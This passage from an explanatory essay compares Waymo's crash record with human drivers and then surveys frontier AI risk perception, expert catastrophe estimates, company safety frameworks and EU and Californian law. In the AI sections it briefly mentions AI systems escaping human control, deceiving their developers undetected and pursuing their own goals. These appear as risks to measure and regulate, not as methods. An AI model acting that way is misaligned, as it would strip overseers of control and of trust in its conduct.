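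Waymo makes two main adjustments. First, drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to include them. Without that correction, the overall ratio for injuries would fall from 5.6 to 3.8. The airbag figures include no such correction and still give a ratio of 5.5, so the correction can't explain most of the advantage. Second, Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

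Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a different problem in an interview with Fortune. He said Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the 271 million miles were driven by versions it no longer uses (Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

### An outside check

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. These include trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, so the researchers read each description and kept only the incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For human drivers, they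 used police records from the same urban areas and years. They left out motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them.

From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. The cars' rate was 68 per cent lower, which makes them 3.2 times as safe by this measure. For injury crashes alone, their rate was 81 per cent lower, a factor of about 5.3, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

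Austin was the exception, with a Waymo crash rate 3 per cent higher than the human rate. But that figure is based on only two crashes in a little over half a million miles. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance, so with one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been almost 50 per cent lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

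San Francisco is Waymo's best city in the company's own data, but Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer crashes there. For injury crashes, the cars were about four times as safe as human drivers in their data, compared with ten times in Waymo's. The difference comes mainly from the estimated human crash rate, which is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' data and 6.71 in Waymo's. Adding unreported crashes raises the lower figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo's cars spend much of their time on crowded city streets. Waymo's adjustment for where its cars drive is reasonable in principle, but it makes the ratio of ten much less certain than the finding that the cars are safer.

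Part of the advantage is unrelated to driving skill, because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes and had no occupants to injure. The results also don't show how safe other companies' cars are. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and its competitors do not, so nobody can calculate the competitors' crash rates.

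### Why the death rate is still unknown

Fatal crashes are so rare that 271 million miles are too few to establish how often self-driving cars kill. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver. At that rate, human drivers would have had 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Waymo drove in the study. Waymo had none, but average human drivers would have had a 33 per cent chance of having none over the same distance.

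Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo had three crashes in its serious-injury category, which includes deaths, so between zero and three were fatal. If all three were fatal, the result would be compatible both with a fleet no safer than human drivers and with one five times as safe. The first would have a 15 per cent chance of three or fewer fatal crashes, and the second would have a 12 per cent chance of three or more.

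Even with no fatal crashes in 271 million miles, one could be fairly confident only that the cars were at least twice as safe as human drivers. A fleet exactly twice as safe would have a 5 per cent chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance. Showing with the same confidence that the cars were five times as safe would take about 680 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo (2026) said in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, so reaching that total would take roughly two more years.

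Until then, the case that the cars prevent deaths depends on the evidence about serious injuries. It's a good case, because many of the same crashes cause both serious injuries and deaths. But a car could in principle avoid most ordinary collisions and still make a rare kind of mistake that kills people.

### Acceptance since the cars arrived

A car this safe has not won most people over, though it should have if they meant what they said in the surveys. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71 per cent would be not too or not at all comfortable, and only 7 per cent would be very or extremely comfortable.

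This doesn't quite refute the surveys. Comfort differs from acceptance, and when Liu and colleagues described a self-driving taxi as five times as safe as a human driver, students still feared it more. Pew also didn't tell respondents the cars' safety record. Meanwhile, Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so a minority of people has been enough to fill the cars.

People who have ridden in self-driving cars are much more comfortable with them than people who haven't. In the Pew survey, 40 per cent of riders said they would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. The Transportation Heartbeat of America, a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, used a looser definition of comfort and found a similar gap. Batur and Pendyala report in *America meets the self-driving car* that 72 per cent of riders would feel comfortable alone in a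 self-driving car, compared with 21 per cent of non-riders.

People who were never afraid of self-driving cars are more likely to ride in one, and that alone could produce the whole gap in fear between riders and non-riders. About 7 per cent of adults in the Heartbeat survey had taken a ride. If 20 per cent of comfortable people had done so but fewer than 3 per cent of the others had, the survey would have had the same results even if riding changed nobody's mind.

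People who have ridden in self-driving cars aren't typical of the public. Batur and Pendyala found that 18 per cent of people with graduate degrees had done so, compared with 3 per cent of those with some college education. The graduate-degree holders were also more comfortable with the cars in general.

Comparing places avoids some of this difficulty, because few people choose where to live based on the taxis. In a poll of more than 3,000 consumers, 52 per cent of those living where Waymo operates thought robotaxi services should be legal, compared with 34 per cent of those living elsewhere. About 30 per cent of parents inside the service areas would let their children ride, compared with 12 per cent outside (Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*). However, Waymo chose its cities, and people in Phoenix or San Francisco may have been keener on new technology before the cars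 came.

Exposure probably explains part of the difference, since the difference also appears among people who only live near the cars, but these polls don't show how much. Giving free rides to randomly chosen people, and asking everyone's opinion before and after, would show how much riding changes opinions. Some demands don't seem to change with experience. About three-quarters of Americans want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong, and riders want this as much as non-riders do.

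### Crashes that cost companies their permission

Regulators have reacted far more to single events than to crash rates. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system struggled to identify her, did not predict that she would step in front of the car, and failed to steer or brake correctly, according to EV Design & Manufacturing's *Automation won't prevent most crashes*. The safety driver behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test about a week later, and in 2020 Uber sold its self-driving division.

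In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a self-driving car run by Cruise, which General Motors then owned. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly because it judged that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. The department said Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxi service at the end of 2024.

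Neither decision depended on a comparison with human drivers. One death is little evidence of Uber's death rate, although human drivers would have been unlikely to kill anyone in the few million miles its test cars had driven. The crashes revealed a car that couldn't recognise a person in an unexpected place and a company that regulators felt they couldn't trust. Slovic and colleagues had argued decades earlier that an accident can matter more as a warning than for the number of people it kills.

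In November 2026 California restricted Waymo's driverless cars after incidents that involved no crash. Three of the cars drove into a closed construction zone on a motorway near Burlingame, and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Sataua reports that the state barred the cars from motorways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The company, which had already suspended its motorway service after similar incidents in May, now stopped it nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of the month Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars over problems with closed motorway lanes and their failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

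Waymo's excellent crash record is a weak defence when a car drives past barriers at motorway speed, because the comparisons behind that record cover ordinary streets. Such a car could eventually kill several road workers, and the earlier fix had not worked. California kept its response narrow, and the cars still run on city streets.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

American regulators have no general rule for how safe a self-driving car must be. Britain is writing one, based on the "careful and competent" standard in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act also requires the official safety principles to be designed to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

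A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose these drivers do 5 per cent of the driving and crash ten times as often as everyone else. If a careful driver's crash rate is 1, the average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45. A car that matched the careful driver would be about one and a half times as safe as the average. That is an improvement, but far less than the four to five times in Liu and colleagues' surveys.

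When the government first proposed the standard, it already described it as safer than the average driver (UK government, 2022). Of the respondents, 56 per cent supported the proposal and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet the proposed one.

In June 2026 the UK government published ten draft principles for how self-driving cars should behave, which include anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding to the emergency services (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). One principle is that the cars should not disproportionately raise the risk to any group of road users. A car that saved many drivers but killed more cyclists could therefore fall short of this principle even if total deaths went down.

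The draft contains no numerical target, mainly because there would be too little evidence to test one before a car is authorised. A rough calculation supports this. A pilot fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 5 million miles. At the American rate that Waymo uses for human drivers, the fleet would have about one crash a year with a serious injury. It would also have a 35 per cent chance of having none, so a year without one would be very weak evidence that the cars were safe. The government will instead monitor how the cars perform on the road and report on it every year.

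The public may expect a higher standard than the draft sets. Support in the government's workshops depended on the standard being well above average driving, and some participants compared it with a driving instructor or the top 5 per cent of drivers. The researchers recommended that the official criteria equate the standard with the very best drivers (Department for Transport). The draft describes it only as higher than average, and calls for comparisons with drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Many ordinary drivers fit that description most of the time, so people who supported the stricter version may not support this one.

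Participants also distrusted information directly from the manufacturers. They expected the authorities to keep enforcing the standard after approval, partly because they feared that companies would let quality slip once people relied on the cars.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Ministers plan to put the final principles to Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). In October the London Assembly's transport committee published a report on driverless cars. The transport writer Christian Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic, welcomed its call for more local control, because central government decides when driverless services can start in the capital. The couple of dozen cars then on trial in London still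 had safety drivers (Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*).

A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving would require, in nearly the same words as the British law, a level of safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver". The UK government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. A manufacturer would also need a system for managing safety, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its cars are free from unreasonable risk, and a way of monitoring the cars in use. Unlike the British law, the quoted standard doesn't require the roads as a whole to become safer.

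The same phrase can refer to different thresholds. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a test for automated lane-keeping that defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. That is a much higher standard than being sober, attentive and law-abiding.

### The cost of waiting

A strict safety standard can itself cause deaths if it keeps out cars that are already safer than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They simulated hundreds of possible futures for American roads, comparing a policy of allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all of the futures in the short term and in all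 of them in the long term, in many cases by more than half a million.

A much simpler model shows that most of the gain from allowing self-driving cars early comes later, when the cars are much safer and more of them are already on the road. Suppose that 36,000 people die on American roads each year, and that self-driving cars take over another 2 per cent of all driving each year once they are allowed. They start out 10 per cent safer than human drivers and improve steadily to 90 per cent safer after 15 years. Allowing them now saves about 56,000 lives in those 15 years. By then they do 30 per cent of the driving, whereas under the stricter policy the first ones would only just be allowed. That head start saves another 9,700 lives a year, or about 146,000 over the following 15 years.

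The result depends on the cars continuing to improve, on people wanting to use them, and on how much people travel. If cheap rides increased total driving by 12 per cent, deaths would rise slightly even if the cars were 10 per cent safer per mile.

The usual reply is that early crashes could turn the public against the technology and delay it for longer than a cautious policy would. Suppose, in the simple model, that a backlash stopped the cars at once and kept them off the roads until ten years after the strict policy would have admitted them. About 68,000 more people would then die over the 30 years than under the strict policy, while early approval without a backlash would save about 202,000 lives. Waiting would be the better choice only if the chance of such a backlash were above roughly 75 per cent.

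So far, the backlashes have been much smaller. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco ended two companies' programmes, but Waymo kept operating after both and expanded. This is some evidence that crashes won't lead to an industry-wide halt, though Waymo may have been spared partly because it was more cautious than its rivals. If regulators had allowed many cars that were only 10 per cent safer than human drivers, there would have been far more crashes for the public to react to.

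In practice, nobody could tell when a car had become 10 per cent safer in terms of deaths. At the human rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, it would take about 12 billion miles to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting that improvement, or about 60 years of driving at Waymo's present pace. A regulator who wanted to follow Kalra and Groves's advice would have to judge the cars by their injury crashes, which are common enough to count, and accept some uncertainty about deaths.

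## Frontier AI, public fears and the limits set so far

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles, enough to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers. Nobody has a comparable record for the disasters people fear from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These disasters include an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, and AI systems escaping human control. AI companies have still set limits, mostly on what a model can do before it needs extra safeguards. A few also say how large a disaster would be unacceptable, but not what probability of such a disaster would be unacceptable.

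### AI on the dread and novelty scales

Frontier AI clearly has some of the qualities that make up novelty, since it is new and even its developers can't fully explain how a model arrives at an answer. Dread is harder to rate because AI poses many different hazards. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has chosen to do so and can ignore the answer, whereas people who die in a pandemic that a terrorist designed with AI had no choice or control.

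A single rating for "artificial intelligence" therefore depends on what people have in mind, and that has probably changed. Hussain and colleagues included AI among the 1,004 risks in the Basel Risk Norms, but they finished collecting ratings in October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Asking about specific developments avoids some of this vagueness. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, wrote 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". They had 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts rate 15 scenarios each. These are the averages on a scale from −100 to +100:

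| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risky for me personally | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Useful | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Good overall | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The public saw more risk than the experts did, but the gap was much smaller than the one over nuclear power in the 1970s. Even the AI experts rated the scenarios as slightly bad overall. The two groups also broadly agreed on which developments were likely (a correlation of 0.73). The main exceptions included the most frightening scenarios, AI destroying humanity or escaping human control, which the public thought more likely than the experts did, while the experts thought it more likely that AI would improve people's health.

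The size of the gap is uncertain. Brauner and colleagues recruited experts through professional contacts and emails to published researchers, and half had worked on AI for five years or less. The experts also answered in English, while the public answered in German.

Feelings seem to influence the public's judgments of AI more than the experts'. People who thought AI riskier also tended to think it less useful, as the affect heuristic predicts, and this correlation was much stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). Usefulness counted about three times as much as risk in the experts' overall judgment of whether AI was good, and about twice as much in the public's.

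Brauner and colleagues didn't measure dread or novelty, but other research gives some clues. They cite Sanguinetti and Palomo, who found that news outlets often portray AI as opaque, autonomous and beyond human control. If novelty makes people suspicious of AI, their suspicion may fade as the technology becomes familiar. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they think AI research is causing unintended consequences. These views did not improve significantly from 2024 to 2025, although AI became much more common in everyday life.

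One year is a short test, and people may judge a technology differently from the scientists behind it. But when the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025, it also found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, much as in its 2022 survey, before ChatGPT was released. Knowledge doesn't reliably reassure people either. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and others in which familiarity was associated with trust. If novelty were the main cause of people's fears, they should have eased by now. Fear of a technology can outlast its novelty, as nuclear power was still the most dreaded item in the 2013 survey, long after it had stopped being new.

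### Present harms and extinction

Critics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their view that such talk draws discussion, research and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the claim that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms or about benefits. People worried more about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, than about extinction, and reading the catastrophic headlines didn't reduce their concern about those harms. This is good evidence about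 ordinary people's worries, but it can't show whether extinction takes up attention that legislators or research funders would otherwise give to discrimination.

People can worry a lot about extinction from AI even if they worry more about misinformation. How worried they seem depends partly on how pollsters ask. In 2023 YouGov compared its questions on AI and extinction with those in another poll. One poll first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. The other asked about AI becoming more intelligent than people, and about pausing AI research, before it mentioned extinction. People may well answer differently after considering nuclear war than after considering a machine smarter than any human.

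These polls measure how worried people are or how likely they think a disaster is, neither of which gives a tolerable risk threshold. One person may think a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance and find that outrageous, while another may put it at 10 per cent and accept it for the sake of new medicines. Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring a threshold for self-driving cars by asking people to accept or reject specific death rates.

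So far, these worries have had limited political effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that the public broadly favours strong AI regulation but considers it a low priority compared with other issues. When few voters prioritise an issue, lobbyists and officials influence policy more than public opinion does.

### What can be counted and what can't

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes data on where companies have deployed AI models, what people use them for, and what has gone wrong. All three kinds of data are incomplete. The main databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, so the number of entries depends on who chooses to report. Researchers can also count successful attacks on a model's safeguards. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks against models from seven companies.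 These show that the safeguards can fail, but not that anyone could do great harm when they do.

Analysts turn such counts into a level of risk by splitting a possible disaster into steps and estimating each one. Suppose criminals attack 10,000 small firms a year with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the firm pays. If 2 per cent of the attacks succeed and each success costs $100,000, the yearly loss is $20 million. If AI then writes the malware and the deceptive emails, so that the number of attacks doubles and the success rate rises to 3 per cent, the loss becomes 20,000 × 0.03 × $100,000, or $60 million. Police and insurers have some data on each number, so analysts can check the estimate against experience. Researchers have built nine models of cyber risk using this method.

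The same method is much less reliable for a biological attack. Analysts would have to estimate how many people would try one, how likely each is to succeed with AI's help, and how many people a successful attack would kill. If each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction.

Loss of control is harder still because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, there is no relevant historical data. Nuclear engineers also had few disasters to learn from, but they could measure how often pumps and valves fail and combine those rates to estimate the risk of an accident. Nobody has a list of the parts that would have to fail for an AI system to deceive its developers undetected, let alone a failure rate for each.

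### Expert estimates of catastrophe

Analysts who lack data can ask experts for estimates. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants see how the group answered and may then revise their own answers. On average, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. The risks with the most severe expected harm included dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective precautions, their average estimate remained above 10 per cent for five kinds of risk and above 5 per cent for all 24.

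These figures are less apocalyptic than they sound, because a "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a million deaths would count as $13 trillion, or 130 times the financial threshold, which Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded. An expert could therefore expect a "catastrophe" from AI-assisted fraud without expecting anyone to die.

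The figures also do not give the probability that at least one catastrophe will happen. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 per cent. If they were all different descriptions of the same disaster, it would be 10 per cent. The true probability must be between these two, since several of the categories overlap. The averages may hide disagreement too. If one expert in ten answered 60 per cent and the rest answered 5 per cent, the average would be 10.5 per cent.

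Some individual estimates are much more pessimistic. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Spread evenly, that is more than 1 per cent a year. He knows the technology well, so his estimate is hard to dismiss as an outsider's panic. But it is one person's judgement, and there is no record to check it against.

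Experts' answers also change with the wording of the question. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey that Scientific American criticised, asked AI researchers in 2023 for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5 per cent. Researchers asked about the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control AI gave a median of 10 per cent. One cause of a disaster can't be more likely than all its causes together, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

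None of this shows that the danger is small, because overconfident experts, like the engineers in the embankment test, can err in either direction. The estimates are good evidence that many well-informed people take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether the chance is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

### Why companies use capability thresholds

AI companies have mostly avoided the problem by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or must not be released. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quote several. One of Meta's thresholds covers a model that can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. OpenAI has one for a model that can speed up AI research so much that, for several months running,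 a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

The main attraction is that a company can test for such abilities before it releases a model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a chain of three quantities: the computing power used to train a model, the model's capabilities, and the risk it poses. Computing power is the easiest to measure but the least informative about danger. Risk is what matters, but estimates of it are still very unreliable. Capabilities are a compromise between the two. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power only to identify models that deserve a closer look, much as the EU's AI Act does with models trained using more than 10^25 calculations.

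A capability threshold doesn't account for conditions outside the model, which affect how dangerous an ability is. A model that can explain how to make a toxin is more dangerous if many people want to use one and less dangerous if hospitals stock the antidote. Companies that ignore these factors may set their thresholds too low or too high. Koessler and colleagues warn that considering whether a capability could cause a disaster, but not how likely it is to, can produce needlessly strict limits.

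Thresholds also differ in what happens when a model crosses them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some companies stop development or release, while others require specific safeguards at each successive threshold. Many thresholds are also vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (a real increase in what an attacker could achieve) without saying how much is meaningful. Two companies could therefore get the same test results for the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

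### Starting from a stated level of risk

Koessler and colleagues proposed that companies keep capability thresholds but derive them from an explicit limit on risk. A company or regulator would first set that limit. Analysts would then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, which would become the capability threshold.

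Suppose a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. If analysts expect 20 people a year to attempt one with the model's help, the model may raise each person's chance of success by at most 1/10,000 ÷ 20, or 1 in 200,000. If safeguards stopped 99 per cent of these attempts, the model could raise the chance of success for each remaining attempt by up to 1 in 2,000. This calculation gives a reason for requiring particular safeguards at a particular level of capability, which a capability threshold alone does not.

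The threshold also depends on how many people are assumed to try. If 200 tried instead of 20, it would be ten times too lenient. No experiment could directly detect a change of 1 in 200,000, so testers would have to measure something easier, such as how often untrained volunteers complete a harmless laboratory task, and then guess how that relates to a real attack.

For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues wanted risk limits to inform decisions without deciding them automatically. They still saw several advantages in having limits. A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company that has spent a fortune on a model to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company check that it isn't treating cyberattacks much more strictly than biological weapons. But a company that must stay below a number has a reason to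 produce low estimates. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh AI's benefits against its dangers. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the best claim to do so, but encouraged companies to start experimenting in the meantime.

### What twelve companies have promised

Few companies have taken up the proposal. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes AI risk management, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

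The frameworks were especially weak on how much risk is tolerable. None expresses a limit as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, specifies more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind explicitly sets no criteria for accepting the risk that an AI system pursues goals of its own, because it regards its thresholds for that risk as exploratory.

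No framework describes a process for deciding what risk is tolerable. Almost all the companies scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input, and almost all scored zero for justifying departures from industry norms. Google DeepMind earned 10 per cent on the first point for drawing on research and on information shared in industry forums, but neither involves asking the public. The NRC, by contrast, published its reactor safety goals in provisional form before adopting them.

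The grades have limits. Stelling and colleagues judged only what the frameworks promise, so a company that is careful in private but writes little down would score badly. They also gave the third-highest score to G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. Other assessments rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while Stelling and colleagues gave the two almost equal scores. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework they had graded, so its score may be out of date. These limits cast little doubt on the finding about tolerable risk, because anyone can check whether a published document contains a probability.

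A company can also withdraw a written promise. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then the company had released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI didn't explain the change, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had found a flaw in the thresholds or had removed them because Grok 4 exceeded them.

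### Marginal risk

Many companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with some baseline. The result depends heavily on which baseline they choose. Suppose a new model would give a would-be attacker a 5 per cent chance of success:

| Baseline | Attacker's chance without the new model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Books and search engines | 1% | 4 percentage points |
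| The company's previous model | 4% | 1 percentage point |
| A rival's model already on sale | 5% | None |

Ziosi and colleagues criticised AI companies in April 2026 for using all these kinds of baseline and others, including human performance. They warned of a "boiling frog" effect, in which risk grows in steps too small for anyone to object to. If every new model is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, and that always counts as a small increase, each model will pass its own test, but the tenth new model will be 2.6 times as risky as the original and the 24th almost ten times.

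French transport regulators also compare new systems with old ones, but they accept only a reference system with a proven record. An AI company can compare its model with one that a competitor released last month, even if nobody knows whether that model is safe.

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards because of what its rivals do. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, the company might lower its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Meta promises to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters on its list, so a model that only matched an existing danger wouldn't require a stop.

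There is a sensible argument for this. If attackers can already use an unprotected model, withholding an equally capable one deprives everyone else of its benefits and barely slows the attackers. The argument works for a single company that can't influence the others, but less well for an industry, because each company's model is part of the baseline for the rest. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, although withdrawing all five would change a great deal.

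### What European and Californian law require

The EU and California have both made company frameworks part of the law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to areas such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Most leading American companies signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

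The Code goes further than most frameworks did. Companies must decide in advance which risks they will accept and leave a safety margin in case their tests missed an ability or users find a way around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave this margin out. Companies must also explain in a report why they consider a model safe enough to release, and under some conditions bring in independent assessors. But the Code lets them express risk in words, such as "moderate" or "unlikely", and set the acceptable level themselves.

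Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, so the law could discourage companies from publishing numbers.

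Unlike the EU, California uses numerical thresholds to define a catastrophe. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

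| | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| MIT's survey | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |

A disaster could thus be catastrophic under Californian law and still fall far short of what OpenAI calls severe. SB 53 also settles part of the argument about baselines. It excludes the risk from information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so a company can't excuse dangerous instructions by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives them too.

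SB 53 doesn't set a probability of catastrophe at which a company must act, and each company decides whether to state one. HSE also chose 50 deaths for its limit on accidents at major industrial sites, but it added a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year.

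## Why the limits differ, and what each would mean for AI

Regulators in other industries have set limits on the probability of harm, which AI law still lacks. If someone applied their rules to human extinction, the highest tolerable chance could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 a year to about 1 in 10^23. It helps to know why a limit was set at its level before applying it to AI, because a limit that reflects the price of cockpit displays, for example, is a poor guide.

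### The limits side by side

The table gives each limit as a yearly risk for one person. The calculations use 100 hours a year in the air for fliers and, for the bystander, a home near a site with 50 launches a year, each carrying the maximum risk allowed. The figures for planes combine all catastrophic failures of a plane's systems. The entries for dread, control and novelty are based on surveys for reactors, planes, cars and food colouring, and are rough judgements for the other hazards.

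| Person at risk | Limit and unit | Yearly equivalent | Dread | Control | Novelty | Consent | Number exposed | Cost of reduction | Evidence on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British worker | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 | Varies | Some | Low | Yes, paid | Millions | Varies | Good |
| Neighbour of a British hazardous site | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 | High | None | Medium | No | Thousands per site | Often high | Mostly models |
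| Neighbour of an American reactor | 0.1% of other accidental deaths | 1 in 2 million | Very high | None | Medium | No | Thousands per plant | High | Mostly models |
| Airline passenger | 1 in 1 billion flight hours per failure condition | 1 in 100,000 | High | Little | Low | Yes | Hundreds of millions | Low per passenger | Good |
| Pilot of a Class I plane | 1 in 1 million flight hours per failure condition | 1 in 1,000 | High | Some | Low | Yes | Hundreds of thousands | High per plane | Good |
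| Bystander at a rocket launch | 1 in 1 million per launch | 1 in 20,000 | Medium | None | Medium | No | Thousands | High | Mostly models |
| Space tourist | None | None | Medium | None | High | Yes, in writing | Very few | High | Poor |
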